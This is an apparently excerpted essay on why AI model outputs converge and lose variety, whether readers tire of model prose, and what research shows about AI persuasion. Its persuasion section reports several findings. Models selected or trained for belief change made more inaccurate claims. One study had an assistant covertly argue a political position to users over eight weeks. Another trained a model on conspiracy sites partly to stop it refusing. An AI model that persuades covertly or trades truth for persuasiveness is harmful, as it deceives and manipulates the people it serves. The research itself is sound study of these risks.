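Another possible cause is the chat template, a fixed format that developers wrap around each request to mark which words come from the user and where the model's answer begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five trained models the same requests with and without the template. Output was more varied without it in 41 of 45 comparisons, including all 15 that involved completing a story. When Llama 3 continued short stories from one collection, its diversity score was 0.38 without the template and 0.19 with it. Asked 1,024 times for a random news item,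 a model using the template wrote mostly about science, while the same model without it also covered sport, health and politics.

The model's parameters were identical in both conditions, so the template affects variety. But it can do so only because the model had already learned in training to answer in a certain way whenever it saw the template's markers. Without them, the model probably relies partly on what it learned in pretraining. The template is better understood as bringing out the trained style than as a separate source of it. More varied answers may also be worse, so a gain in diversity doesn't show that readers would prefer the answers given without the template.

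Pretraining probably doesn't cause the narrowing, since base models are more varied than the models developers make from them. But it largely determines which outputs a narrowed model favours. For example, if the base model most often names a missing person Elara, later training that favours likely outputs will make the name even more common.

### Different models, similar ideas

Switching models helps a reader who is tired of one model's style only if the others write differently, and in one sense they do. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* describes a classifier that identified with 97% accuracy which of five chatbots had written a text, compared with 20% for random guessing. ChatGPT, for example, tended to explain things in detail, while Claude was more concise. The differences remained after the researchers rephrased, translated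 or summarised the texts.

But models that write in different styles can still produce the same ideas. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same open-ended prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Ten prompts came from the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test in which people list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a shoe. Another 100 came from real users' requests to chatbots. The team grouped the models by release date and measured how much their answers differed in meaning, comparing only models from different companies.

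On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On real users' requests, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check whether a company with many models was driving the result, the team repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period, and the distance fell every time.

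Typicality bias could produce this convergence without any contact between companies. Suppose two companies' base models have learned from similar web text and both tell the three coffee jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The models will tell the same joke 38% of the time. If each company then trains on its own raters' preferences, and both models move to 97%, 3% and 0.2%, they will match 93% of the time.

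Other explanations are at least as plausible. Companies train on the same web pages and on one another's outputs, and Patel and colleagues say their analysis can't account for such hidden links. They also treated each list of uses as a single text, so lists that had only become more alike in length or layout might seem closer in meaning. The drop on real requests is probably too small for most users to notice, but a user who asks several chatbots for an unusual use for a shoe seems to get less variety now than in 2023.

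### Asking the model for more variety

Zhang and colleagues argue that much of the base model's variety survives mode collapse and can be recovered through prompting, without further training. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks for several outputs at once, each with its probability. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. The most typical response to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, while the most typical response to a request for five jokes with their probabilities is a list of different jokes.

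In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request. For the opening "Without a goodbye", the model's responses were about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapsed mid-song. With Tülu 3, the method recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity on poems, while direct requests retained less than a quarter.

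Most of the benefit may come from asking for a list. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One output per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for probabilities seems to have helped with poems and stories, but for jokes the plain list did almost as well as the list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on open-ended questions, using a score that combines the number of distinct answers with their quality. Across 50 answers per question, GPT-4o scored 11.0% when the prompt simply asked for every answer it could think of and 8.7% when it also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B scored 10.0% and 9.2%. With the wording that Zhang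 and colleagues proposed, the probabilities made almost no difference.

The two papers tested different things, and many of Liu and colleagues' questions call for answers much shorter than a story. Their results make it doubtful that the probabilities matter in general, but they support the broader point that a model can produce more variety when asked.

Asking a model for a list of answers can increase variety but lower quality. When Liu and colleagues chose a model at random for each question, asking it for every possible answer gave about 28 distinct answers out of 50, compared with 14 when they repeatedly asked for one. But the average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and later items in a list tended to be worse than earlier ones. The quality scores came from a reward model, which may mark down unusual answers, so readers might judge the loss to be smaller.

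Karouzos and colleagues claim that developers can't fix the narrowing after training, but they tested only one change. They stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, which restored almost no variety. This is good evidence that the reasoning format isn't to blame, but it doesn't rule out other changes to the prompt. In these results, lists and plain formatting both appear to help. But most people who want a story will ask for only one, so the default still determines what they read.

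### Images and web pages

Developers of image generators also train on people's aesthetic preferences, often at an earlier stage. An aesthetic predictor is a small model that estimates how highly people would rate the look of an image. The non-profit LAION released a well-known one in 2022 that scores images from 1 to 10, and the developers of early versions of Stable Diffusion used its scores to select training images. An image reward model scores an image based on the prompt as well. ImageReward and PickScore, both from 2023, were trained on people's comparisons of generated images, and the Diffusion-DPO method trains an image generator directly on such comparisons.

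Filtering training images by predicted taste can narrow style more abruptly than a reward does. If the predictor scores soft light and blurred backgrounds slightly higher, a plain photograph in hard light may fall just below the cut-off, and the generator never learns from it. No KL penalty limits this effect, because the generator has no earlier, more varied version to stay close to. Even when an image generator's narrow style comes from pretraining, preferences may have contributed, because a model of people's preferences may have chosen the pretraining data.

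People often describe the result as the "AI look", with waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and dull composition. Krea, an image company that released a model in 2025 intended to avoid this look, partly blamed aesthetic predictors. It said LAION's predictor favoured bright images, soft textures and pictures of women. Krea had a product to promote, but its explanation fits how these filters work.

AI-generated web pages often have purple gradients and the same few typefaces. Pretraining data may explain this more than raters' taste does. In 2025 Adam Wathan, who created the popular web design toolkit Tailwind, jokingly apologised for making the buttons in its example designs indigo, because AI-generated pages had turned indigo too. Many developers had copied the examples, so the colour became typical of the web pages that models learned from.

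Raters would have had little reason to correct the models' tendency to use purple. Someone comparing two web pages will probably notice a broken menu before a familiar colour, and a purple button looks good the first time. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that short written guidance on type and colour steered its Claude models away from such defaults, so the models could already produce other designs. Researchers would have to generate the same pages at each stage of training, as Karouzos and colleagues did with stories, to learn whether preference training strengthened the tendency or left it unchanged.

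## Whether readers tire of recognisable model writing

In July 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts online as roon attributed complaints about AI writing to heavy use, saying that model prose is basically fine but its mannerisms become grating with so much exposure. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, added a thought experiment in which someone shows a current model's output to herself five years ago. Her earlier self, who had never used ChatGPT, might well admire a paragraph that now makes her wince.

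The thought experiment keeps the text the same and changes only the reader, so it reasonably supports the claim that the reader has changed, but it doesn't show how. In 2021 she had read almost no model prose, had less practice at noticing its faults, would have assumed that a person wrote the paragraph, and would have taken its polish as a sign of effort. Any of these could explain why she would have liked it more.

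### Four explanations

Roon's explanation is that readers tire of sentences like "It wasn't a bridge, it was a promise" through repetition, as they would of an overplayed song, and that they would tire just as quickly of a human columnist who kept writing them.

Another possibility is that readers learn to notice flaws with practice. The sentence about the bridge was always weak, because it sounds profound and says very little, but a reader may need to see several like it before she notices. Meskin thought this happened to students who kept seeing Kinkade's paintings.

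Readers may also dislike model writing because of its source. Once they have learned that certain phrases usually come from an AI, those phrases remind them that nobody is speaking to them. Or they may dislike it because fluency is no longer a sign of effort. Fluent prose used to take skill and time, so it suggested that the writer cared, but now anyone can generate it in seconds.

Readers may object to a text because an AI helped write it or because little effort went into it, and the two objections are easy to confuse. Suppose a man spends three evenings working with a chatbot on a condolence letter. A reader who dislikes AI authorship will mind, but one who cares only about effort will not. If the man instead copies a letter from an old etiquette book in two minutes, only the reader who cares about effort should mind.

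| Explanation | When liking should fall | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | After many texts in the style, whoever wrote them | A long break or a change of style |
| Flaws that practice reveals | Once the reader can see the flaws, even if a teacher points them out in an hour | Better writing |
| Dislike of the source | Whenever the reader suspects an AI, even in the first text | Learning that a person wrote it |
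| Loss of a sign of effort | Once the reader knows that polish is cheap | Evidence that the writer worked on it |

These explanations imply different faults in the training signal. If readers grow bored, the only fault would be that raters' preferences change over time. If readers notice flaws late, those preferences would also have been a poor measure of quality from the start. If readers are reacting to the source or the lack of effort, a new style would help only until they learned to recognise it too.

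The explanations can also work together. Someone who reads hundreds of chatbot answers gets bored, and learns to see their faults and recognise their style, over the same few months. So roon's hypothesis starts from an observation, that heavy users complain most, which fits all four explanations.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

The closest evidence on change over time comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the warmth of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction by a chosen amount. They made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of their own.

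The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to these versions. Each person talked to the same version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Helpfulness ratings were about the same for warm and cold versions and held steady.

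Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points. The cold versions' rise therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing between them. If both trends had continued, the warm versions' lead would have disappeared in the seventh week, but they were still ahead when the trial ended after the fourth.

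Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate people's long-term approval of warmth. Their data support this well. The version people preferred on the first day was still preferred a month later, but by just over a third of the original margin.

However, the trial varied warmth, not prose style, so it can't show whether people tire of em dashes, stock metaphors or characters called Elara. All five versions came from the same Llama model and probably shared many habits of phrasing. If those habits had become irritating within 20 short conversations, ratings of the cold versions might have fallen too. They rose instead, but a heavy user has far more than 20 conversations in a month.

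Even for warmth, the trial doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Participants knew from the start that they were talking to an AI, so discovering the source can't explain why they cooled. But they may have seen through the friendliness, since someone might need a few conversations to notice the flaw in a chatbot that claims experiences it never had. Their sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones.

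People also became more attached to the warm versions while enjoying them less. They reported more sadness when conversations ended and a greater wish for AI companionship in future. In 23% of participants, across all versions, this sadness grew over the month while liking fell. A developer therefore can't assume that people who keep using a model still like it.

### Imitations of famous authors

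Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested prose style directly, though at only one point in time. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts programmes to produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, including 20 sample excerpts from each author. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human passages with AI ones without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage and the one closer to the author's style. None of the writers judged their own work.

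The table gives the odds ratio for choosing the AI passage, followed by the share of comparisons that the AI passage won.

| Readers and question | AI with a prompt only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, closeness to style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| MFA writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, closeness to style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

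The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they are. Each one divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which gives the square of the ordinary odds. If the AI wins 58% of the time, for example, those odds are 0.58/0.42 = 1.38 and 0.42/0.58 = 0.72, and their ratio is 1.9. The paper reports the win rates for fine-tuned text, and those for prompted text can be calculated from the odds ratios. The "six- to eight-fold" preference for human writing that the paper reports among MFA writers therefore means that they chose the human passage about two and a half to three times as often as the AI one.

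These results also indicate that trained and untrained readers disagree about the same texts, which the earlier comparison of critics and business students could not establish. MFA writers preferred the prompted AI passages to the human ones 27% of the time, while general readers preferred the same AI passages 57% of the time. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another about quality (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the MFA writers).

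Chakrabarty and colleagues say fine-tuning won over the MFA writers because it removed recognisable AI quirks, such as a high density of clichés. Pangram, a commercial program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the comparisons involving prompted passages, the odds that an MFA writer would choose a passage for its style fell by a factor of 6.3 as the detector's score rose from 0 to 1.

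The last figure, the factor of 6.3, probably reflects the same preference for human writing as the odds ratio of 0.16 in the table, so it adds less evidence than it seems to. It is almost exactly 1 divided by 0.16, and the detector flagged nearly all the prompted AI passages and none of the human ones, so its score was almost equivalent to labelling each passage as human or AI.

A mediation analysis estimated how much of the link between detector score and preference is explained by features the researchers could measure. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link in prompted text and 1.3% after fine-tuning, which was not clearly different from zero. Three features together accounted for 25.4% in prompted text. Clichés therefore seem to be part of what the MFA writers disliked, but about three quarters of the link remains unexplained.

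It seems likely that fine-tuning also improved the writing in ways other than removing quirks. General readers hadn't marked down detectable text before fine-tuning, so removing quirks alone wouldn't explain why they chose the AI passage for quality 70% of the time afterwards, up from 57%. The fine-tuned set covered fewer authors and only one of the three models, which might explain some of the rise.

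The study best supports the explanation, among the four, that practice reveals flaws. Trained readers notice clichés that casual readers may enjoy, and the trained readers were the ones who objected. Dislike of the source remains possible, because an MFA writer might have recognised a passage as AI-written from its clichés and marked it down for being AI-written. But the study is evidence against the idea that readers can sense the absence of a human author from the words alone, because the MFA writers preferred the fine-tuned passages, which no person wrote either. Nobody laboured over those passages, since fine-tuning a model and generating text cost a median of $81 per author.

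The study provides little evidence about repetition. The researchers grouped readers by literary training but didn't measure how much model prose each had read, and no reader came back months later to judge again. The gap between MFA writers and general readers is a difference between people, so it doesn't show whether any reader's judgment changed with exposure. The writers might have objected just as strongly to those clichés in 2021, in which case Ball's thought experiment would fail for them.

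Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared unlabelled AI and human passages and 54% preferred the AI ones. The readers chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical. Still, chatbots had been in wide use for more than three years by then, and most of these readers had apparently not come to dislike model prose enough to reject it in short, unlabelled passages.

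### Who can recognise model prose

Readers can tire of a style without knowing where it comes from. They have to suspect that an AI wrote the text before they can dislike it for its source or lack of effort, and most people are bad at recognising AI writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants judged news texts by people and by six language models, and rated both almost identically. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of accusations of AI use in Amazon reviews, cites earlier experiments in which 4,600 people were right 50% to 52% of the time and training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

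Some people who often use language models are far better at recognising AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to label non-fiction articles as human or AI-written. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles but also about 52% of the human ones. The five who often used them flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. Across 300 articles, the majority vote of those five was wrong once, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or came from a model told to sound human.

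People with little experience distrusted any unusual word and anything in a neutral tone, and assumed that people make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI does. The frequent users recognised words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", as well as formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. Their knowledge had gaps, though, and one of them caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the articles o1-pro wrote to sound human.

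The study doesn't prove that using chatbots creates this skill. Russell and colleagues found one excellent detector among their first five recruits and then looked for four more people with a similar background, so all five may have been good judges of prose before they used ChatGPT. But people probably can't learn which words a model overuses without reading a lot of its output.

Recognising a style is also different from disliking it. Russell and colleagues didn't ask the freelancers whether they enjoyed the articles, and the best detectors were people who chose to work with model prose regularly. The study does establish that some heavy users can reliably identify the source of a text, so a dislike of AI authorship could affect them in a way that it rarely affects other readers, who will often suspect the wrong texts. An Amazon reviewer who calls a book AI-generated may be an experienced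 user who has recognised the style, or someone who has mistaken a human author's fancy vocabulary for a machine's.

Many people have now seen enough model writing that they could recognise it. Pew Research Center reports that about half of American adults use AI chatbots, 24% of them daily. People who avoid chatbots still come across model writing online. According to EMARKETER's *AI-written content floods the web, raising the value of proprietary brand assets*, Pew examined a sample of 10,000 web pages from July 2026 and found signs of AI authorship in 35% of those published since ChatGPT's release.

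### What readers say they do

The strongest complaints come from software developers. Cynthia Dunlop, co-author of a book on writing for developers, asked readers of technical blogs how they respond when they think an AI wrote or helped write a post. She reports 668 answers in *Wow, looks like Claude just wrote another blog post*. Of these readers, 78% said they stop reading immediately, 71% said they avoid the author in future, and 57% said they try to vote the post down. Given the choice, 98% preferred an author's own awkward English to a version polished by a language model.

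These percentages almost certainly overstate how readers in general feel. Dunlop recruited respondents through posts on X, Bluesky and LinkedIn, and people who feel strongly about AI writing were more likely to answer. The survey was anonymous, so nobody knows how many respondents were developers. Cantrill (2026), in *The revolt of the reader*, replies that active social media users are the people most likely to share writing they like. That may be a good reason for a blogger to care about their opinions, but it doesn't make these users representative of readers in general.

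Dunlop's questions were also about posts that readers *think* involved AI. The answers therefore show how people say they treat posts they suspect, but little about whether they would tire of the same prose if they suspected nothing. Many comments were about the author. One respondent wrote that blogs are "fundamentally about who wrote it", and others said they could no longer trust the writer's expertise. A few criticised the prose itself, for example for restating the same pitch in different words.

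Cantrill, a software engineer, states the effort explanation most clearly. He argues that readers shouldn't have to labour over a sentence that its writer didn't work to create. Dunlop's companion survey, *Why developers use LLMs to write blog posts*, suggests why polish has become a poor guide to effort. Among the developers who always wrote with a language model, 40% had never written a blog post before, so readers who take clean, confident prose as a sign of an experienced writer will now often be wrong.

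In *LLM Voice*, Fowler (2026), also a software engineer, says that his desire to read on fades as he begins to sense a language model's voice, sometimes until he feels revulsion. He will gladly put up with the style from a friend with Parkinson's disease, who needs a model's help to write, for the sake of the friend's ideas. He does not say whether the style grates on him less in that case, but if it does, repetition alone probably does not explain his revulsion. He also doubts his ability to detect model prose, since some phrases he dislikes turn out to be what younger colleagues actually say.

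What people say about model prose doesn't always match what they choose. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) showed 20 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies language models, pairs of passages from scientific papers. Each pair contained an original and a version improved by GPT-3.5, without labels. The researchers tended to find the improved version clearer, more exciting and even slightly more authentic. Yet the five they interviewed afterwards were generally negative about AI writing.

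These readers probably knew model prose better than most people. If familiarity had made them tire of it, they should have preferred the originals. Dislike of the source fits the mismatch better. It also fits comments in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) from readers who felt that a text lost its warmth once they learned AI was involved. But the study of these readers was a small pilot with an old model, and the originals were academic introductions, which leave plenty of room for improvement. A reader might also welcome clearer prose in one paper but be tired of it after a hundred.

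### Writers who avoid sounding like AI

Some of the best-known words in model prose have become rarer, as we might expect if people had tired of it. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million scientific preprints. "Delve" and "intricate" became much more common after ChatGPT's release, then started to decline in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly identified words that ChatGPT overuses. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but attracts less suspicion, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta conclude that some authors were still using language models but removing the words that would reveal it.

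Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*. They analysed 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. The table shows how often two of the best-known words appeared per 10,000 words.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delve" | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| "underscore" | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

Authors who wanted to hide their use of AI would presumably have cut both words. Kosch and colleagues therefore think that newer models stopped producing "delve", while authors kept using the models as before.

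The timing favours Geng and Trotta's account of how the decline began. Other researchers had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, but OpenAI released that model in May 2024, after use of the words had started to fall. Kosch and colleagues have only one set of papers a year, so they can't date the change as precisely. Their explanation may still be right about the following two years, when newer models replaced the ones that had made "delve" famous.

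The rise in dashes is harder to reconcile with widespread avoidance of the signs of AI writing, because dashes are probably the best-known sign. In CHI papers, dashes between words rose from 1.21 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026, the highest rate in the conference's history. This is only one year's figure, but the Pew sample also shows a rise, with em dashes about twice as common as in 2023.

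Experiments on editing have also had mixed results. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people revised model-written drafts to match their own style. They removed 23% of the 254 em dashes but seldom removed words associated with AI. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), writers who were warned that a detector would scan their work did not differ from unwarned writers on any feature of their writing that the study measured.

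People can avoid the style when asked to. In Mezeklieva's *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (2026), participants took turns editing a news article, each working from the previous person's version. They tried to make it sound more human than the work of a simulated AI model that had supposedly learned from all the earlier edits. They kept finding new ways to make the article sound human, but its vocabulary became steadily less varied.

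Morteza Dehghani, a professor at the University of Southern California, told Axios (*AI is changing how we write and speak*, 2026) that even people who don't use language models are starting to write more like them, because they want their writing to sound as powerful. If he is right, these people have presumably not tired of the style.

Even if writers avoid words associated with AI, that would be weak evidence that they are tired of them. A scientist may like the word "delve" and still delete it because she fears a reviewer will accuse her of using ChatGPT.

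### Testing the repetition hypothesis

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied how much model prose people read and then repeatedly measured how much they liked it. Such an experiment would be feasible and could distinguish between all four explanations.

The main difficulty is that nearly everyone has already read a lot of model prose. Researchers could avoid this by training a model to write with mannerisms that no chatbot is known for. Some should be harmless, such as often opening a paragraph with the time of day, and others should be real faults, such as closing with a sentence that sounds wise but adds nothing.

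Volunteers would receive 20 short texts a day for eight weeks, including recipes, news summaries and stories. The researchers would randomly assign each volunteer to a group in which none, two or all 20 of the daily texts had the mannerisms, for a total of 0, 112 or 1,120 such texts. With the invented values used earlier, liking returned to its starting point after 375 texts, about a third of the largest total.

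The researchers would tell half the volunteers in each group that an AI wrote the texts and the other half that people did. To keep both statements true, they could hire writers to produce some of the texts in the same style. They could also tell some volunteers how many minutes each text had taken to write. A separate group would read none of the texts but have a one-hour lesson on the style's faults.

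Everyone would choose between pairs of new passages with the same content, one with the mannerisms and one without. They would do this at the start, after two, four and eight weeks, and again after a month's break. If repetition is the cause, liking should fall most among people who read the most, whether the mannerisms are faults or harmless and whoever the author was, and much of it should return after the break. If practice helps readers notice flaws, liking should fall only for the faults, the lesson should have much the same effect as weeks of reading, and the break should change little. If readers dislike the source, liking should fall mainly in the group that knows an AI wrote the texts. If they dislike the lack of a sign of effort, it should fall mainly for texts that took a minute to write, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

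The experiment would need about 116 people per group, each making 20 choices. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a group that chooses the mannered passage 57% of the time, as general readers did with prompted AI text, and one that chooses it 50% of the time. Each group would have to make about 800 choices if every choice were independent, but choices by the same person tend to be alike, and a correlation of 0.1 between them raises the number to about 2,300. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants for a month, so an experiment of this size is realistic. Researchers would also have to record who drops out, because the people most irritated by the style are the most likely to quit, and averaging only those who remain would make the style look more tolerable than it is.

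## Persuasion: what can be measured and whether it lasts

Persuasion seems to offer a measure of success that doesn't depend on taste. A lifeboat charity can send out two appeal letters and see which raises more money, whereas a poem has no result apart from what readers think of it. Developers could therefore train a persuasive model on money raised or beliefs changed instead of on raters' choices.

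A fundraising letter can succeed in four ways that don't always occur together. It can seem persuasive, so that a reader says it would convince people. It can change her belief about how badly the charity needs money, or change her behaviour, so that she gives £20. It can also change her belief for good reasons, because its claims are true and relevant. A letter that falsely claimed the charity would have to sell its boat on Friday might succeed in the first three ways but not the fourth.

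Asking raters to compare two letters mostly measures which one seems more persuasive. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings of a message's effectiveness may overstate its real effect. They combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and, where a study offered a choice of measures, used the one closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. On average, language models and people were about equally persuasive, but results varied widely between studies, and only one of the twelve comparisons measured behaviour.

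Counting donations measures what donors do directly, instead of inferring it from what raters say. It also makes disagreement easier to handle, because money from different donors can be added up, unlike their tastes. But the total doesn't measure the letter's quality, since the letter that raises the most may do so by lying, or by making people feel so guilty that they never open another one. The signal is valid for donations on the day, but a developer who trains on it still has to find out whether the effect lasts and what the model will do to increase donations.

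### Rewarding a change of mind

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on rewarding belief change. The researchers asked 76,977 UK adults to talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

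The team built a reward model by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's belief. In later experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. This is best-of-n selection using a reward model trained on measured belief change instead of raters' choices.

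| Persuading models | Effect without the reward model | Gain from the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Open models with only basic chat training | 7.3 points | 2.32 points |
| Models already trained by their developers | 9.8 points | 0.63 points |

With the reward model's help, the small Llama 3.1 8B became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain for developer-trained models was less consistent, at close to zero in one study and 0.80 points in the next. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. If so, training reduces variety in arguments as it does in stories, and best-of-n selection gains little when all 12 candidate replies make the same point.

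Other ways of training on belief change have given conflicting results. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which added only 0.26 points, a gain that chance could explain. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that imitation helped but preference training didn't. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on conspiracy websites, partly to stop it refusing requests, and then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used a variant of DPO on pairs of arguments for the same claim, favoring the one that had changed readers' ratings more.

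In their experiment, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. The model trained to imitate persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the model trained only on conspiracy websites, and preference training added just 0.03. With about 167 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.2, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain from preference training. The two teams also used different formats, one testing conversations and the other single texts. Developers can evidently optimise for measured belief change, but the success of one method doesn't guarantee that another will work.

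### More facts, fewer of them true

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. A prompt that told them to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that simply told them to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on psychological techniques, such as appealing to the other person's moral values, did worse than the simple prompt. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion.

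The reward model raised the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain, so the model seems to have selected for something else as well.

People who change their minds because they have learned relevant facts do so for good reasons, so the researchers checked whether the models' claims were accurate. They used a language model with web search and compared a sample of its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

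| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to open models | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Training the same models on persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (could be chance) | +4.89 points |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

The prompt to use facts also reduced accuracy. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. When the researchers combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate.

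The false claims may not have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it was no more persuasive. This is a weak test because the increase was so small. However, the researchers also found that conversations with more false claims weren't more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. The errors therefore look like a by-product of making many claims, perhaps because a model that has to keep producing them runs out of true ones.

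If a system is rewarded for changing people's beliefs, it gets as much credit for a false claim as for an equally persuasive true one. A rater who knew the subject, by contrast, might object to the false claim.

### How much remains later

A month after the first of their three studies, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same issues again. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect of a single short conversation with GPT-4o remained.

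The follow-up doesn't show whether the gain from the reward model lasts. According to the preprint's methods section, the first study used no persuasion training. The reward model came later and learned from beliefs measured at the time of the conversation, so it had no information about which arguments people would still accept a month later.

Suppose one argument changes people's ratings by 10 points but keeps only 20% of its effect after a month, while another changes them by 7 points and keeps 50%. After a month, the second argument has the larger effect, 3.5 points compared with 2, but a reward based on the immediate change would favour the first. If all arguments lost the same share of their effect, the immediate ranking would still be right after a month.

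*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI still had a larger effect on attitudes than human experts at follow-up, although very little of either effect remained. AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 at follow-up. The human experts' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

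Another of its experiments measured behaviour. Among 2,888 participants, AI brought in more real-money donations than professional canvassers did. Participants also rated the AI higher on all seven of the questionnaire's measures of what makes people give, so the persuader with the higher ratings also raised more money. About four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on a new decision about donating.

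Whether that matters depends on what the charity needs. A lifeboat station raising money for a new engine keeps the donations from its first appeal even if donors later forget the argument. A charity that relies on people giving every year needs persuasion that lasts, and a model trained on first donations may not provide it.

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to take part in a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) instead tested persuasion during ordinary use of an AI assistant. For 1,422 participants, the assistant was supposed to argue covertly for or against universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) when an opportunity arose. After eight weeks, their views differed little from those of 1,738 people in two comparison groups.

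The main difficulty may have been getting people to encounter the argument. Only 44% of the participants had even one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side, and the average was 1.2 conversations over the eight weeks. The result is therefore better evidence of how rarely such conversations arise than of how well they work. Hackenburg and colleagues had noted that people may not choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot outside a study. The researchers who ran the eight-week study planned a second follow-up survey but didn't carry it out, so they can't tell whether any small effect grew or faded.

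Only repeated conversations can show how people respond as they get to know a persuader. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides more than 30,000 conversational turns for studying this, from 770 Italian adults who took part in four waves. A shorter experiment found that a model's influence can decline within a single session.

### Ten questions with the same persuader

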